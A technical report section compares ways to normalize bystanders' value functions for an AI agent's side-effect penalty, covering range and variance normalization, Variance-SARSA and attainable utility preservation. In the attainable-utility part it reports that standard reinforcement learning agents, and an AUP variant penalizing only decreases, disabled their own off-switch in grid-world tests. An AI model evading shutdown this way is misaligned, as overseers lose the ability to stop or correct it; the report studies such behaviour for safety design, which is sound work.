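They also do not fix a weakness that Arrow noticed and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) also describes: adding an outcome that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the reference set gains a state in which the building burns down, with a value of −1,000 for Ana, 0 for Ben and −50 for Cara. Ana's range doubles and her normalized loss falls to 0.01, while Ben's and Cara's losses do not change. This happens even if no action available to the agent could start a fire.

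### The maximin rule and equal shares

The maximin rule is related to a solution in bargaining theory. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky considered people who can all gain from an agreement and who get a known fallback outcome if they don't reach one. Each person's best gain is the largest improvement over the fallback that any feasible agreement offers them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same share of their best gain, and makes that share as large as possible.

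Suppose two neighbors share a machine for 10 hours. One can use all 10 hours and the other at most 5, and each values all their own usable hours equally. Each gets two-thirds of what they would get alone, so the first gets 6 hours 40 minutes and the second gets 3 hours 20 minutes. Multiplying one neighbor's values by 1,000 doesn't change the split.

The maximin rule, which minimizes the largest normalized loss, has a similar effect. Suppose the agent could shift harm from Ben to Cara, adding 0.01 to her normalized loss for every 0.01 it takes off his. It would have no reason to do so under the sum rule, but under the maximin rule it would keep shifting harm until both normalized losses were 0.2, which is 0.2 points for Ben and 20 points for Cara.

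Kalai and Smorodinsky measure gains from the fallback, while the range also covers everything below it, so the analogy is not exact. If the baseline is the fallback, Ben and Cara are already at their best values and have no possible gain to divide by. A version for losses would divide each person's loss by the furthest that person could fall from the baseline. That distance is 40 points for Ana, 1 for Ben and 100 for Cara, so the normalized losses would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and Ana's would count the most.

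A maximin rule can also apply to people's normalized values themselves. Yves Sprumont axiomatized one such rule in 2013. It gives priority to the worst-off person, then to the next worst-off. After the action, Ana's normalized value is 0.02, Ben's is 0.7 and Cara's is 0.9. The agent would then prioritize Ana, who was almost as badly off before it acted.

Rules that equalize can conflict with the expected-utility axioms. Peitler and Schlag point out that no preference obeying those axioms can produce the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The maximin penalty has the same problem. Suppose one action gives Ben a normalized loss of 0.3 and Cara a loss of 0.1, and another does the reverse. Each action has a penalty of 0.3, but tossing a coin between them gives both people an expected loss of 0.2. An agent that applies the penalty to expected losses therefore prefers the coin toss to either action, whereas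 an expected-utility maximizer that ranked the two actions equally would be indifferent between them and the coin toss.

### Two-level preferences and the case of Sophie

MacAskill and colleagues argue against range normalization in a different setting, where one person is uncertain which moral theory is true. She weights each theory's verdict by her credence in it, the probability she assigns to its being true, so she needs a common scale for theories just as the agent needs one for people. Ted Lockhart had proposed the zero-one rule for this purpose.

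Their example is Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. The absolutist theory has only two levels, with lying at the bottom, so the choice spans its whole range. If her family has four members and each life counts as one of the ten billion, the choice spans about 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and MacAskill and colleagues calculate that this would hold even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

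They conclude that range normalization does not give theories "equal say", meaning equal influence for equal credence. It gives theories with two levels far too much influence compared with theories that have rare extremes at both ends. They also prove that variance normalization does better on their preferred measures of influence.

The same arithmetic applies to bystanders. If Ben cares only whether his garden gate is green, repainting it another color is a loss of his whole range, or 1.0. Ana's scale runs from an early death to a flourishing life, so a broken wrist might be a loss of only 20 points out of 1,000, or 0.02. The agent would therefore let 49 people like Ana break their wrists to avoid repainting Ben's gate.

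Real people may not resemble this Ben. An absolutist theory can give every lie the same low value, but a person who loves his green gate would still rather see it repainted than break his own wrist. Once the reference set includes injury and death, his range grows and the gate becomes a small part of it. So the Sophie case is a weaker objection to range normalization for people than for theories, as long as the learned value functions are reasonably complete.

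A programmer who models a bystander as pursuing a goal will naturally give a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, as Krakovna and colleagues did with their future tasks. The resulting value function has close to two levels, whatever the person is like. Range normalization then favors the people the agent has modeled most crudely.

Complete value functions have the opposite problem. Everyone has some catastrophe at the bottom of their scale, and people differ in how far down they put it. If death lies 10,000 points below an ordinary day for one person and 1,000 for another, the same everyday loss of 10 points counts as roughly 0.001 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the person who dreads disaster more gets less protection from everyday harms.

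Equal influence is also less clearly the right goal for theories than for people. MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Defenders of the zero-one rule, such as Isbell and Segal, have appealed to fairness to people. They claim only that society should count everyone's best outcome the same, not that it feels the same to everyone.

Peitler and Schlag give an example in which the effect looks reasonable. A monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Under the single price, students' consumer surplus (what they would have paid minus what they do pay) falls from $10,000 to $2,500, while adults' surplus rises from $61,250 to $80,000. The single price gives the larger total in dollars. Normalization divides each group's surplus by what it would be if the good were sold at cost. The students' share then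 falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults' share rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so separate prices are better if the groups are the same size. Dividing by the range protects students because they have less money at stake, which many people would consider fair when nobody compensates them.

Defenders and critics of range normalization disagree about the redundancy axiom. Under this axiom, a redundant state's exact position between a person's best and worst doesn't affect anybody's weight. MacAskill and colleagues object to the range because it ignores how values are distributed between the extremes. Anyone who finds the Sophie case decisive has to reject the axiom.

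Normalizing also affects what people gain by exaggerating. Aziz (2019) notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that when a rule maximizes the sum of unnormalized utilities, a person who reports the highest utility for every item gets every item. Range normalization prevents that, but people can still gain by exaggerating the contrast between outcomes. If Ana convinces the agent that every state she values below 30 is worth 0 to her and every other state is worth 1,000, her fall from 40 to 20 counts as 1.0 instead of 0.02. Since the agent learns from behavior, she would have to act as if she were indifferent between states she claims to like equally, and would sometimes end up with the one she likes less.

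### A scale that rests on two estimates

Learned value functions contain errors, and errors in the highest and lowest values do the most damage because the range is calculated from those two. Cara's range depends on a single bad state. If the agent estimates its value at −950 instead of −50, her normalized loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If the agent has never seen the state and leaves it out, all her remaining reference values are 50 and her range is zero. She still loses 10 points between the baseline and the outcome, which the reference set excludes. Her function therefore can't be treated the way MacAskill and colleagues treat flat functions, which they leave as they are because a theory indifferent between all options can't affect the choice. In practice, small estimation errors would keep the range from being exactly zero. If her estimates ran from 49.5 to 50.5, her normalized loss would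 be 10 instead of 0.1.

Random errors also tend to widen the range, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high and the lowest too low. Suppose each of Ben's 100 values has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. His estimated range would then be about 1.45 on average instead of 1, and a loss of 0.3 would count as about 0.21. With 10,000 reference states, the range would be about 1.74 and the loss would count as about 0.17. So a bystander whom the agent knows poorly gets less protection than one it knows well, unless the agent's data omit that person's extremes, in which case the bystander gets too much.

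A designer could make the range less sensitive to a single bad estimate by ignoring the top and bottom 5% of each person's values. This would barely change Ana's range, but it would remove the only state that gives Cara a range.

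## Variance normalization: dividing by the spread of a person's values

The range uses only a person's best and worst values. The standard deviation uses all of them. To compute it, the agent averages the person's values over the reference set, squares the distance of each value from that average, averages the squares and takes the square root:

σᵢ = √( Σ w(s) · (Vᵢ(s) − mᵢ)² )

Here w(s) is the weight of state s, the weights add up to 1, and mᵢ is the average of Vᵢ. Variance normalization divides the loss by this number:

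normalized loss of i = Lᵢ / σᵢ

Dividing a person's values by their standard deviation, σ, cancels the unit, as dividing by the range does. The variance is σ², so people whose values have the same standard deviation also have the same variance.

| | Loss | Standard deviation | Normalized loss | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 292 | 0.07 | 4% |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 36% |
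| Cara | 10 | 9.95 | 1.01 | 60% |

The penalty is 1.67 under the sum rule and 1.01 under the maximin rule, where it comes entirely from Cara's loss. Cara's loss contributes the most because her values barely vary. Her value is 50 in 99 of the 100 reference states, so a fall to 40 is unusual for her, although it takes her only a tenth of the way to her worst state. Ana's fall of 20 points moves her down just two reference values.

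Random estimation errors distort the standard deviation less than they distort the range. If each of Ben's values has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, his σ rises from 0.5 to 0.51, and his loss counts as 0.59 instead of 0.6, whether the reference set has 100 states or 10,000. A single large error still matters, though. If the agent estimates Cara's bad state at −950 instead of −50, her loss counts as 0.1, a tenfold drop, as with the range. If the agent has never seen that state, her spread comes entirely from small errors. With estimates spaced evenly from 49.5 to 50.5, her σ would be 0.29 and her loss would count as 34.

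### Rare events count for more

For a person whose values have only two levels, the gap between the levels equals 1/√(q(1 − q)) standard deviations, where q is the share of reference states at the lower level. The gap is smallest, at 2 standard deviations, when the two levels are equally common. It is 3.3 when a tenth of the states are at the lower level, 10 when one in a hundred is, and 32 when one in a thousand is.

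Under range normalization, the agent would let 49 people like Ana break their wrists rather than repaint the gate of the neighbor who cares only whether it is green. If the gate is green in half of the reference states, variance normalization lowers that number to 29. The improvement is modest because Ana's values are spread evenly. If 98 of her 100 values were 500, with one at 0 and one at 1,000, her σ would be 71, a broken wrist would count as 0.28, and the number would fall to 7.

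But if the gate is green in 99 of the 100 states, repainting it counts as 10 standard deviations, and the agent would accept 146 broken wrists among people with Ana's original values. So variance normalization limits two-level preferences only when both levels are common in the reference set. Likewise, in the case of Sophie and the murderer at her door, the absolutist theory loses its excessive influence only if it forbids a fair share of the options.

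### Equal say as distance from indifference

The main argument for variance normalization comes from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, in which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord try to make "equal say" precise. They work with moral theories, each of which assigns every option a choice-worthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

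Their example of unequal influence contrasts total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of well-being, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person. If we match the two scales on worlds with one inhabitant, then in a world of billions the stakes are enormous on the total view and tiny on the average view. The total view therefore determines the answer to almost every practical question, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we match the scales on worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants instead, the average view determines almost every answer.

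A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision. MacAskill and colleagues therefore measure a theory's influence by how far its choice-worthiness function is from the nearest function that gives every option the same value. They scale the theories so that this distance is the same for each.

With two options, A and B, the picture is a flat map. The choice-worthiness of A runs along one axis and that of B along the other, and the indifferent functions form the diagonal. A theory that assigns −4 to A and 1 to B is a point on the map. The nearest point on the diagonal is (−1.5, −1.5), where both coordinates equal the theory's average, and the straight-line distance to it is 3.54. With n options, the same reasoning gives

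distance = √( Σ (Vⱼ − m)² ) = √n · σ

where Vⱼ is the choice-worthiness of option j and m is the average. Giving every theory the same distance therefore gives every theory the same standard deviation.

The published proof leaves out √n and equates the distance with the standard deviation, although in the example the distance is 3.54 and the standard deviation is 2.5. The error is harmless if n is the same for everyone, because it changes every distance by the same factor. But if a designer applied the distance rule to people with reference sets of different sizes, someone with 400 reference states would end up with half the standard deviation of someone with 100. Dividing each distance by √n avoids this.

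The result also depends on how one measures distance. MacAskill and colleagues prove what follows from two other standard measures:

- The largest-gap measure takes the biggest difference on any single option. The distance to the nearest indifferent function is half the range, so equal say leads to range normalization.
- The absolute measure adds up the differences over all options. The nearest indifferent function is then the one set at the median, and equal say leads to dividing by the average distance from the median.

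Suppose two value functions over 100 states start out flat. Raising half of the states by 1 and lowering the other half by 1 makes the first function look like Ben's, with a gap of 2 between its levels. Lowering a single state makes the second look like Cara's. If both must end up equally far from indifference, the single state can fall by 2 under the largest-gap measure, by about 10 under the straight-line (Euclidean) measure and by 100 under the absolute measure. Depending on the measure, Cara's one catastrophe can therefore count the same as Ben's whole range, about five times as much, or 50 times as much.

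MacAskill and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously correct here and that there are infinitely many other measures in the same family. It differs from the others in treating all directions in the space alike, and they leave the choice between the three measures to "mathematical taste". They do reject dividing by the gap between the mean and the best or worst value, because it corresponds to no natural distance. The idea that influence is distance from indifference is itself a proposal. Leicht (2023) offers an alternative that gives every theory the same fixed sum of choice-worthiness to distribute over the options, as in elections where each voter can divide a number of points among the candidates. A sum depends on the zero point, though. If we set each person's zero at their worst value, the rule becomes Sen's, which fails the mirror-image test.

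### Equal say as voting power

The other argument uses the idea of voting power from the study of elections. A voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the outcome when we know nothing about how everyone else will vote. MacAskill and colleagues apply this to theories by adding a tiny amount of credence, p, to one theory and asking how often the decision changes.

Suppose that before the addition, B scores higher than A by some gap when all theories are combined. The addition shifts the gap in favor of A by roughly p times the difference in value between A and B under the theory. The decision flips only if the original gap was smaller than this shift. If we know only that the gap's distribution is smooth, the chance of a flip is proportional to the shift, and so to that difference in value. Averaged over all pairs of options, a theory's chance of being decisive is proportional to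 its average difference between two options, so giving theories equal power means dividing each by that average, which is mean-difference normalization.

MacAskill and colleagues think this ignores how much is at stake. On a utilitarian view, deciding whether to prick someone with a pin matters much less than deciding whether a million people die. So they multiply the chance of deciding by the gain from deciding, which is again the difference between the two options. The product contains the square of that difference, and the average squared difference between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance. Equal power in this sense therefore leads to variance normalization. They require the gain to be measured in the same normalized unit used to add up the theories.

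MacAskill and colleagues give a full proof for the mean difference. For variance, they only tell the reader to multiply every step by the difference between the options, which works because this difference doesn't depend on p. Both results need assumptions about the unknown verdicts of the other theories, mainly that no option is more likely to be favored than any other. Whether power should include the size of the gain is a judgment. They call including it the more natural formulation, and they prefer variance overall because it is the only normalizer that both of their arguments support.

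For the three bystanders, the candidates give the following normalized losses:

| Normalizer | Argument behind it | Ana | Ben | Cara | Cara's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the range | Largest-gap distance | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 24% |
| Standard deviation | Euclidean distance; power with gains | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 60% |
| Mean difference | Power without gains | 0.06 | 0.60 | 5.05 | 88% |
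| Mean distance from the median | Absolute distance | 0.08 | 0.60 | 10.00 | 94% |

Ben's normalizer is 0.5 in every row, so the table shows directly how the others compare with him. MacAskill and colleagues compared variance, mean difference and distance from the median on drawings of four typical theories and found no clear intuition in favor of any of the three measures. The measures looked fairly similar in those drawings, but they differ by a factor of ten for a value function as lopsided as Cara's.

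### Variance-SARSA

These arguments concern a single choice, but a reinforcement learning agent makes many choices in a row. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned variance normalization into a learning algorithm for an agent that is uncertain between ethical theories. Each theory i has a credence Cᵢ and a function Wᵢ that gives the choice-worthiness of every step and plays the part of a reward. The algorithm, Variance-SARSA, works as follows:

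1. For each theory, the agent learns a separate function Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total choice-worthiness it can expect by that theory's standard if it takes action a in state s and follows its actual policy from then on.
2. In each state, it takes the average μᵢ(s) of Qᵢ over the available actions and computes the variance around it. It then averages these variances over the states it visits, which gives σᵢ².
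3. It takes the action with the highest total Σ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε), where ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero.
4. It observes the next state s′, chooses its next action a′ in the same way, and moves Qᵢ(s, a) towards Wᵢ + γᵢ · Qᵢ(s′, a′).

The last step makes the algorithm on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of what the agent will actually do next. (SARSA is short for state, action, reward, state, action.) Q-learning, the more common method, assumes that the agent will always take the best next action by theory i's standard. With several theories this assumption is wrong, because the agent may follow a different theory at the next step.

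Ecoffet and Lehman show the consequence in a small grid world. A runaway trolley is heading for several people, and the agent can stop it by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but must first lie to a guard who protects him. Under a deontological theory, which evaluates actions by rules, the lie is bad and the push is much worse. Lying without pushing is pointless under every theory. The agent trained with Q-learning often lied and then didn't push, because the utilitarian Q-value for lying was computed as if the push would follow. The agent trained with Variance-SARSA did this only because of small training instabilities.

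Ecoffet and Lehman also derive the normalizer from a budget. Every theory gets the same number of points to spend on votes for and against actions, a vote uses points equal to the square of its size, and the votes must be proportional to the theory's real preferences. Centering the votes on the average action uses the fewest points, and dividing them by σᵢ then makes them as large as the budget allows. The derivation assumes that the agent passes through the same sequence of states however the theories vote, which Ecoffet and Lehman call a strong simplification.

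The algorithm may not converge. If the σᵢ were fixed, it would be equivalent to ordinary SARSA with a weighted sum of rewards, but they depend on which states the agent visits, and so on its policy. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which two theories have equal credence and favor different first actions by the same margin. Each action leads to a state where the action values differ widely under the theory that favored it and only slightly under the other. Taking an action therefore raises the normalizer of the theory that favored it, which shrinks that theory's votes, so the agent switches to the other action. The same then happens to the other theory, and the agent keeps switching back and forth indefinitely. Choosing each action half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman sketch a variant that could learn such a random policy, but they did not test it. In their own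 experiments, the variances did converge.

### The trolley experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman trained small neural networks for 10 million steps on each of four grid-world versions of the trolley problem, varying the credences and drawing X, the number of people on the track, from 1 to 10. They then mapped the agent's choice for 300 credences and 300 values of X.

In the classic trolley problem, the agent can do nothing and let the trolley hit X people, or switch it to a track where it hits one. The utilitarian values are −X for doing nothing and −1 for switching. The deontological values are 0 and −1, because under this theory the agent is responsible only for harm it causes. When the agent added up credence-weighted values, multiplying the deontological −1 by 10 changed its choices considerably, although −10 expresses the same preference. With variance normalization, the multiplication made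 no difference.

They compared this with Nash voting, in which a separate learner for each theory spends a budget of votes as tactically as it can. In the classic problem, the theory with the higher credence won under Nash voting regardless of X, while under variance normalization the agent switched more readily as X grew.

That result depends on averaging the variance over states. If X = 5 is treated as an isolated choice, the utilitarian values −5 and −1 have a standard deviation of 2, so the gap of 4 counts as 2. The deontological values 0 and −1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap of 1 also counts as 2. With equal credences the agent is indifferent, and it would also be indifferent at X = 10, since two options are always two standard deviations apart. When X varies evenly between 1 and 10, the averaged utilitarian σ is about 2.6. Saving four people then counts as 1.5 and saving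 nine as 3.5, against 2 for the deontological objection, so the agent switches once X is above 6.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that normalizing within each choice can not only ignore the stakes but also lead a person to a plan that is worse on every theory she considers possible. Suppose she has equal credence in two theories and expects an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but doesn't know which. She will then choose between an uneven option, worth 5 on the strengthened theory and 1 on the other, and an even option, worth 4 on both. With only two options, the gap between them is the same size on each theory after normalization, so she follows the strengthened theory and takes the uneven option. Before she hears the argument, that plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on either theory, while always choosing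 the even option has a value of 4 on both.

A version of this problem with bystanders requires no change in credence. Suppose an agent adds up three people's normalized values and faces three choices in a row. In each, acting gives two people one point and takes three points from the third, with a different person losing each time. If the agent normalizes within each choice, the loss counts the same as each gain, so it acts all three times and leaves everyone a point worse off. If it averages each person's variance over the three choices, as Variance-SARSA does, the loss counts three times as much as each gain, so the agent never acts.

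The double version of the trolley problem tests whether an agent will compromise between two moral theories. The agent can push a large man, switch the trolley to a track with two people, or do nothing. In that order, the utilitarian values are −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological values are −4, −1 and 0. At X = 5 the two sets have the same standard deviation, so with equal credences we can add them directly, which gives −5, −3 and −5. Switching has the highest total and is the best compromise, although neither theory ranks it first. Agents with variance normalization chose it whenever the credences were fairly close, while Nash voting produced it only as a rare artifact.

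Variance normalization did badly when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic problem, with a value of −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never took this action at any credence. But its mere availability made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had switched before. The sums for X = 5 are these:

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday | Standard deviation | Gap between switching and doing nothing |
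|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −5 | −300 | 140 | 4/140 = 0.03 |
| Deontological | −1 | 0 | −10 | 4.5 | 1/4.5 = 0.22 |

The two theories tied in this state without doomsday. Adding it makes the deontological objection count almost eight times as much as the four lives, so the agent switches only if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds about 89%. With equal credences, the agent would switch only if more than 30 people were on the track.

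Removing options that are worse on every theory would solve this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the doomsday option would remain if a single theory favored it, however small that theory's credence. Nash voting did not have this problem here.

Range normalization has the same weakness, as we saw when we added a burning building to the reference set, but the addition affects Ana and Cara differently under variance normalization. Ana's normalized loss falls only from 0.069 to 0.061, rather than by half, because one state in 101 has a limited effect on her σ. Cara's range did not change, but her σ rises from 9.95 to 13.9, so her normalized loss falls from 1.01 to 0.72.

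Even a copy of an existing state can do this. If the designer lists Cara's bad state ten times, once for each room in which the accident might happen, her loss counts as 0.35 instead of 1.01, while Ana's and Ben's barely change. Copies do not change the range. MacAskill and colleagues would divide the original state's weight among its versions, using weights from the decision-maker's prior probabilities. Gustafsson replies that adding a genuinely new option with the same value as an old one can still change the variance. He also cites the social choice theorist Marcus Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues neither motivate nor justify their weights.

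### From theories to bystanders

*Moral Uncertainty* (2020) draws a parallel between the two problems, in which theories correspond to individuals and choice-worthiness to individual utility. It also notes that theories have credences, whereas individuals normally all count the same. Credences have to add up to 1 because at most one theory is true. A designer should not make bystanders' caring coefficients add up to 1, because bystanders are all real and each newcomer would then reduce the protection of those already there. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) replaces Ecoffet and Lehman's credences with a ranking of theories that allows ties. Ranking people would be harder to defend, because the smallest loss to a higher-ranked person would outweigh any loss to a lower-ranked one.

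Part of the argument from voting power also applies to bystanders. A bystander's caring coefficient replaces credence, and bystanders have equal say if a tiny increase in any one person's coefficient improves the agent's decisions for that person by the same amount, in normalized units. But the proof assumes an agent that adds up both gains and losses, while a side-effect penalty counts only losses. Under the maximin rule, a slightly higher coefficient changes nothing unless the person already has the largest loss. The assumption of ignorance is also less plausible for people, because we know a good deal about what bystanders want, and most of them dislike the same fires and floods.

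Variance-SARSA needs more changes because its σᵢ measures how much the agent's available actions differ by theory i's standard, while σ in the table of Ana, Ben and Cara measures how much each person's value differs between states of the world, whatever brings those states about. These two measures can differ greatly. Suppose that in every state the agent visits, it has two actions, which differ by 20 points for Ana, 0.3 for Ben and 10 for Cara. The standard deviations across actions are 10, 0.15 and 5, so each person's loss from the action they value less counts as exactly 2. A passer-by to whom the agent's choices never make more than a thousandth of a point of difference would also get a 2. Equal say over the agent's decisions is then a strange goal, since it gives the passer-by as much influence as the people whose lives the agent can upset.

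The doomsday problem also arises when we divide each person's values by their spread across actions. Suppose we replace the two theories with two neighbors, and an agent in their building gains access to the gas main. In an explosion, the first neighbor would lose 300 points and the second would lose 10. If the other stakes are the same as in the doomsday table, their standard deviations are 140 and 4.5. A point lost by the first neighbor then counts about a thirty-first as much as a point lost by the second. Before the agent had access, it counted a quarter as much. The weight falls even though the agent would never touch the gas.

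The constant ε makes no difference for a theory with zero variance, because such a theory is indifferent between all the actions the agent encounters. But Cara's spread is zero if her bad state is missing from the reference set and her estimates contain no errors, and her loss of 10 is then divided by √0.000001 and counts as 10,000. The effect of ε also depends on the bystander's arbitrary unit. If all of Ben's values are divided by 1,000, his σ is 0.0005, ε is no longer negligible, and his loss counts as 0.27 instead of 0.6.

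A designer can avoid the endless switching by fixing every σ before the agent starts training on the penalty, as with the range. The penalty is then an ordinary weighted sum of losses. If σ were instead computed during training, an agent whose work took it into situations where Ana has a lot at stake would raise her σ and so reduce its own penalty for the small harms it does her.

Fixed weights also help preserve a guarantee that Ecoffet and Lehman prove. Once the variances have settled, the agent never takes an action if another is at least as good on every theory and better on one. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a guarantee of this kind can fail when credences change with the context. If a rule responds to credences and contexts can shift them arbitrarily, the rule can violate even unanimous preferences. A designer who lets caring coefficients depend on the situation, for example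 by giving Ben more weight when the agent is in his kitchen, could face the same problem.

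## Attainable-utility normalization: dividing by what a person could still achieve

Range and variance normalization both depend on a reference set. Attainable-utility normalization needs only the present situation, because it divides a bystander's loss by the value that the person could still attain if the agent did nothing:

normalized loss of i = Lᵢ / Vᵢ(baseline)

The formula adapts a side-effect penalty that protected what the agent itself could still achieve and divided by a single number for all its value functions. When the value functions belong to different people, dividing every loss by a shared number gives very different results from dividing each person's loss by their own number.

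### Preserving the agent's own options

Designers sometimes write the wrong reward function and correct it later, which helps only if the agent has not already done irreversible damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore want the agent to preserve its ability to pursue many other goals, since nobody knows in advance which goal the corrected reward will express. They call the method attainable utility preservation (AUP), where a goal's attainable utility is the highest total future reward the agent could still collect by pursuing it.

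The designer supplies a set of n auxiliary reward functions. While learning its task, the agent also learns Qᵢ(s, a) for each of them, the utility it could still attain for goal i after taking action a in state s. One of the actions, written ∅, is to do nothing. The agent then computes

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and receives R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. (This λ has nothing to do with the one that measured choice noise.) Suppose that three goals are worth 100, 60 and 40 if the agent does nothing, and 90, 30 and 40 if it pushes a crate into a corner. PENALTY is 40, SCALE is 200, and at λ = 0.67 the push costs the agent about 0.13 points of reward.

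Turner and colleagues tested this in 2019 on five grid worlds with a few dozen states each. A standard reinforcement learning agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The AUP agent, which planned nine steps ahead and had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, got the best possible outcome in all five worlds. As few as five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that damage to the environment makes most goals harder to reach, so a handful of them can substitute for the correct one.

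PENALTY counts gains in attainable utility as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, evading shutdown raises the agent's attainable utility for almost every goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would not penalize it. In the tests, the variant that counted only decreases did disable the switch.

Penalizing gains is a poor fit for bystanders because the agent would be penalized as much for making Ana 20 points better off as for making her 20 points worse off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a penalty that averages only the decreases across several value functions, which is closer to the losses in this report's formula.

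AUP also protects other people only indirectly, because the options it preserves are the agent's own (*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, 2026). An agent that locks a door and keeps the key loses no options, but Ana can't get in. To protect Ana, a designer has to replace the auxiliary Qᵢ with value functions that describe what she and the other bystanders can achieve.

### What a weight of 1 means

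Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty weight λ mean the same thing in different environments. In four of the test worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so all the auxiliary values are zero and PENALTY equals SCALE. Its reward for reaching the goal is then 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 it earns 0.33, but if λ is above 1, its reward for finishing would be negative, so it never finishes. Turner and colleagues point out that this holds even though the auxiliary goals are random and the environments differ.

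A later version of AUP drops SCALE and divides the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals instead, as Turner (2022) sets out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, applied this version to SafeLife, a game with billions of states built on Conway's Game of Life. The auxiliary goal was the output of a neural network trained on random exploration. With a final weight of 0.1, the agent earned 98% of an unpenalized agent's reward on one task and caused just over half the side effects that the unpenalized agent did. It became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights. Without SCALE, those thresholds depend on the unit of the network's output, so they are little help in choosing the weight for another network.

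The threshold of 1 needs a new interpretation when the values belong to bystanders. Their lives go on after the agent finishes its task, so finishing doesn't reduce their values to zero. If all values are positive and only losses count, PENALTY equals SCALE only when an action reduces every bystander's value to zero. The weight is then the task reward that the designer would give up to prevent such an action.

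### One denominator for everyone

Ana, Ben and Cara have values of 40, 1 and 50 if the agent does nothing, so SCALE is 91.

| | Loss | Loss ÷ 91 | Share of the sum | Loss ÷ own attainable value | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0.220 | 66% | 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 | 50% |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.003 | 1% | 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3 | 30% |
| Cara | 10 | 0.110 | 33% | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 | 20% |

Dividing all three raw losses by the shared denominator of 91 doesn't change their shares. Ana still determines the penalty under the maximin rule.

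Turner and colleagues wanted the penalty to be "roughly invariant to the absolute magnitude" of the auxiliary values. They prove that changing every auxiliary reward function from R to cR + b, with the same positive c and the same b, multiplies PENALTY by c. A common change of unit also multiplies SCALE by c, so it cancels when PENALTY is divided by SCALE.

The constant b does not cancel. A reward of b at every step adds b/(1 − γ) to each value, which is 250 · b at Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996. These additions disappear from PENALTY, which contains only differences, but accumulate in SCALE. Turner and colleagues offer the sum of no-op values as a scale only when all auxiliary rewards are positive, and in their theorem they claim full invariance only for a different scale, which is itself a penalty.

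Neither result applies when only one value function changes. If all of Ben's values grow a thousandfold, SCALE rises to 1,090 and his loss counts as 0.275, against 0.018 for Ana and 0.009 for Cara. He now accounts for 91% of the penalty, as he did without normalization. Rescaling one person's values can also change the agent's decision. With a task reward of 25 and a weight of 80, the penalty is 26.6, so the agent does not act. If Ana's values are halved, SCALE falls to 71 and the penalty falls to 22.9, so the agent acts.

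These objections don't apply in the setting for which Turner and colleagues designed SCALE. They drew all auxiliary rewards at random between 0 and 1, so the goals already had the same unit, and SCALE only had to keep the size of the penalty comparable across situations. Different people's learned value functions are not guaranteed to share a unit. SCALE also doesn't convert the unit of the agent's own task reward. Turner and colleagues show that if the designer multiplies this reward by c, λ must also be multiplied by c to leave the agent's behavior unchanged.

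A shared denominator also makes the protection of some people depend on how large other people's attainable values are. Suppose a fourth person moves into the building with an attainable value of 910, and the action doesn't affect them. SCALE rises from 91 to 1,001, and the penalty for harming Ana, Ben and Cara falls from 0.33 to 0.03.

### A mild action as the unit

Turner and colleagues' other scale is the penalty of some mild action. Suppose that running a vacuum cleaner for a minute lowers Ana's value by 5 points, Ben's by 0.1 and Cara's by 1. The shared scale is then 6.1, and the action that lowers their values by 30.3 points in total is about as bad as five minutes of vacuuming. Both numbers are sums of differences, so adding a constant to anyone's values changes neither.

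The idea works better with a separate denominator for each person. Dividing each person's loss by their loss from a minute of the vacuum cleaner's noise gives 4 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 10 for Cara. Each person's unit and zero point cancel, but the result assumes that a minute of noise is equally bad for all three. If the noise doesn't bother Ben at all, his denominator is zero and his ratio is undefined.

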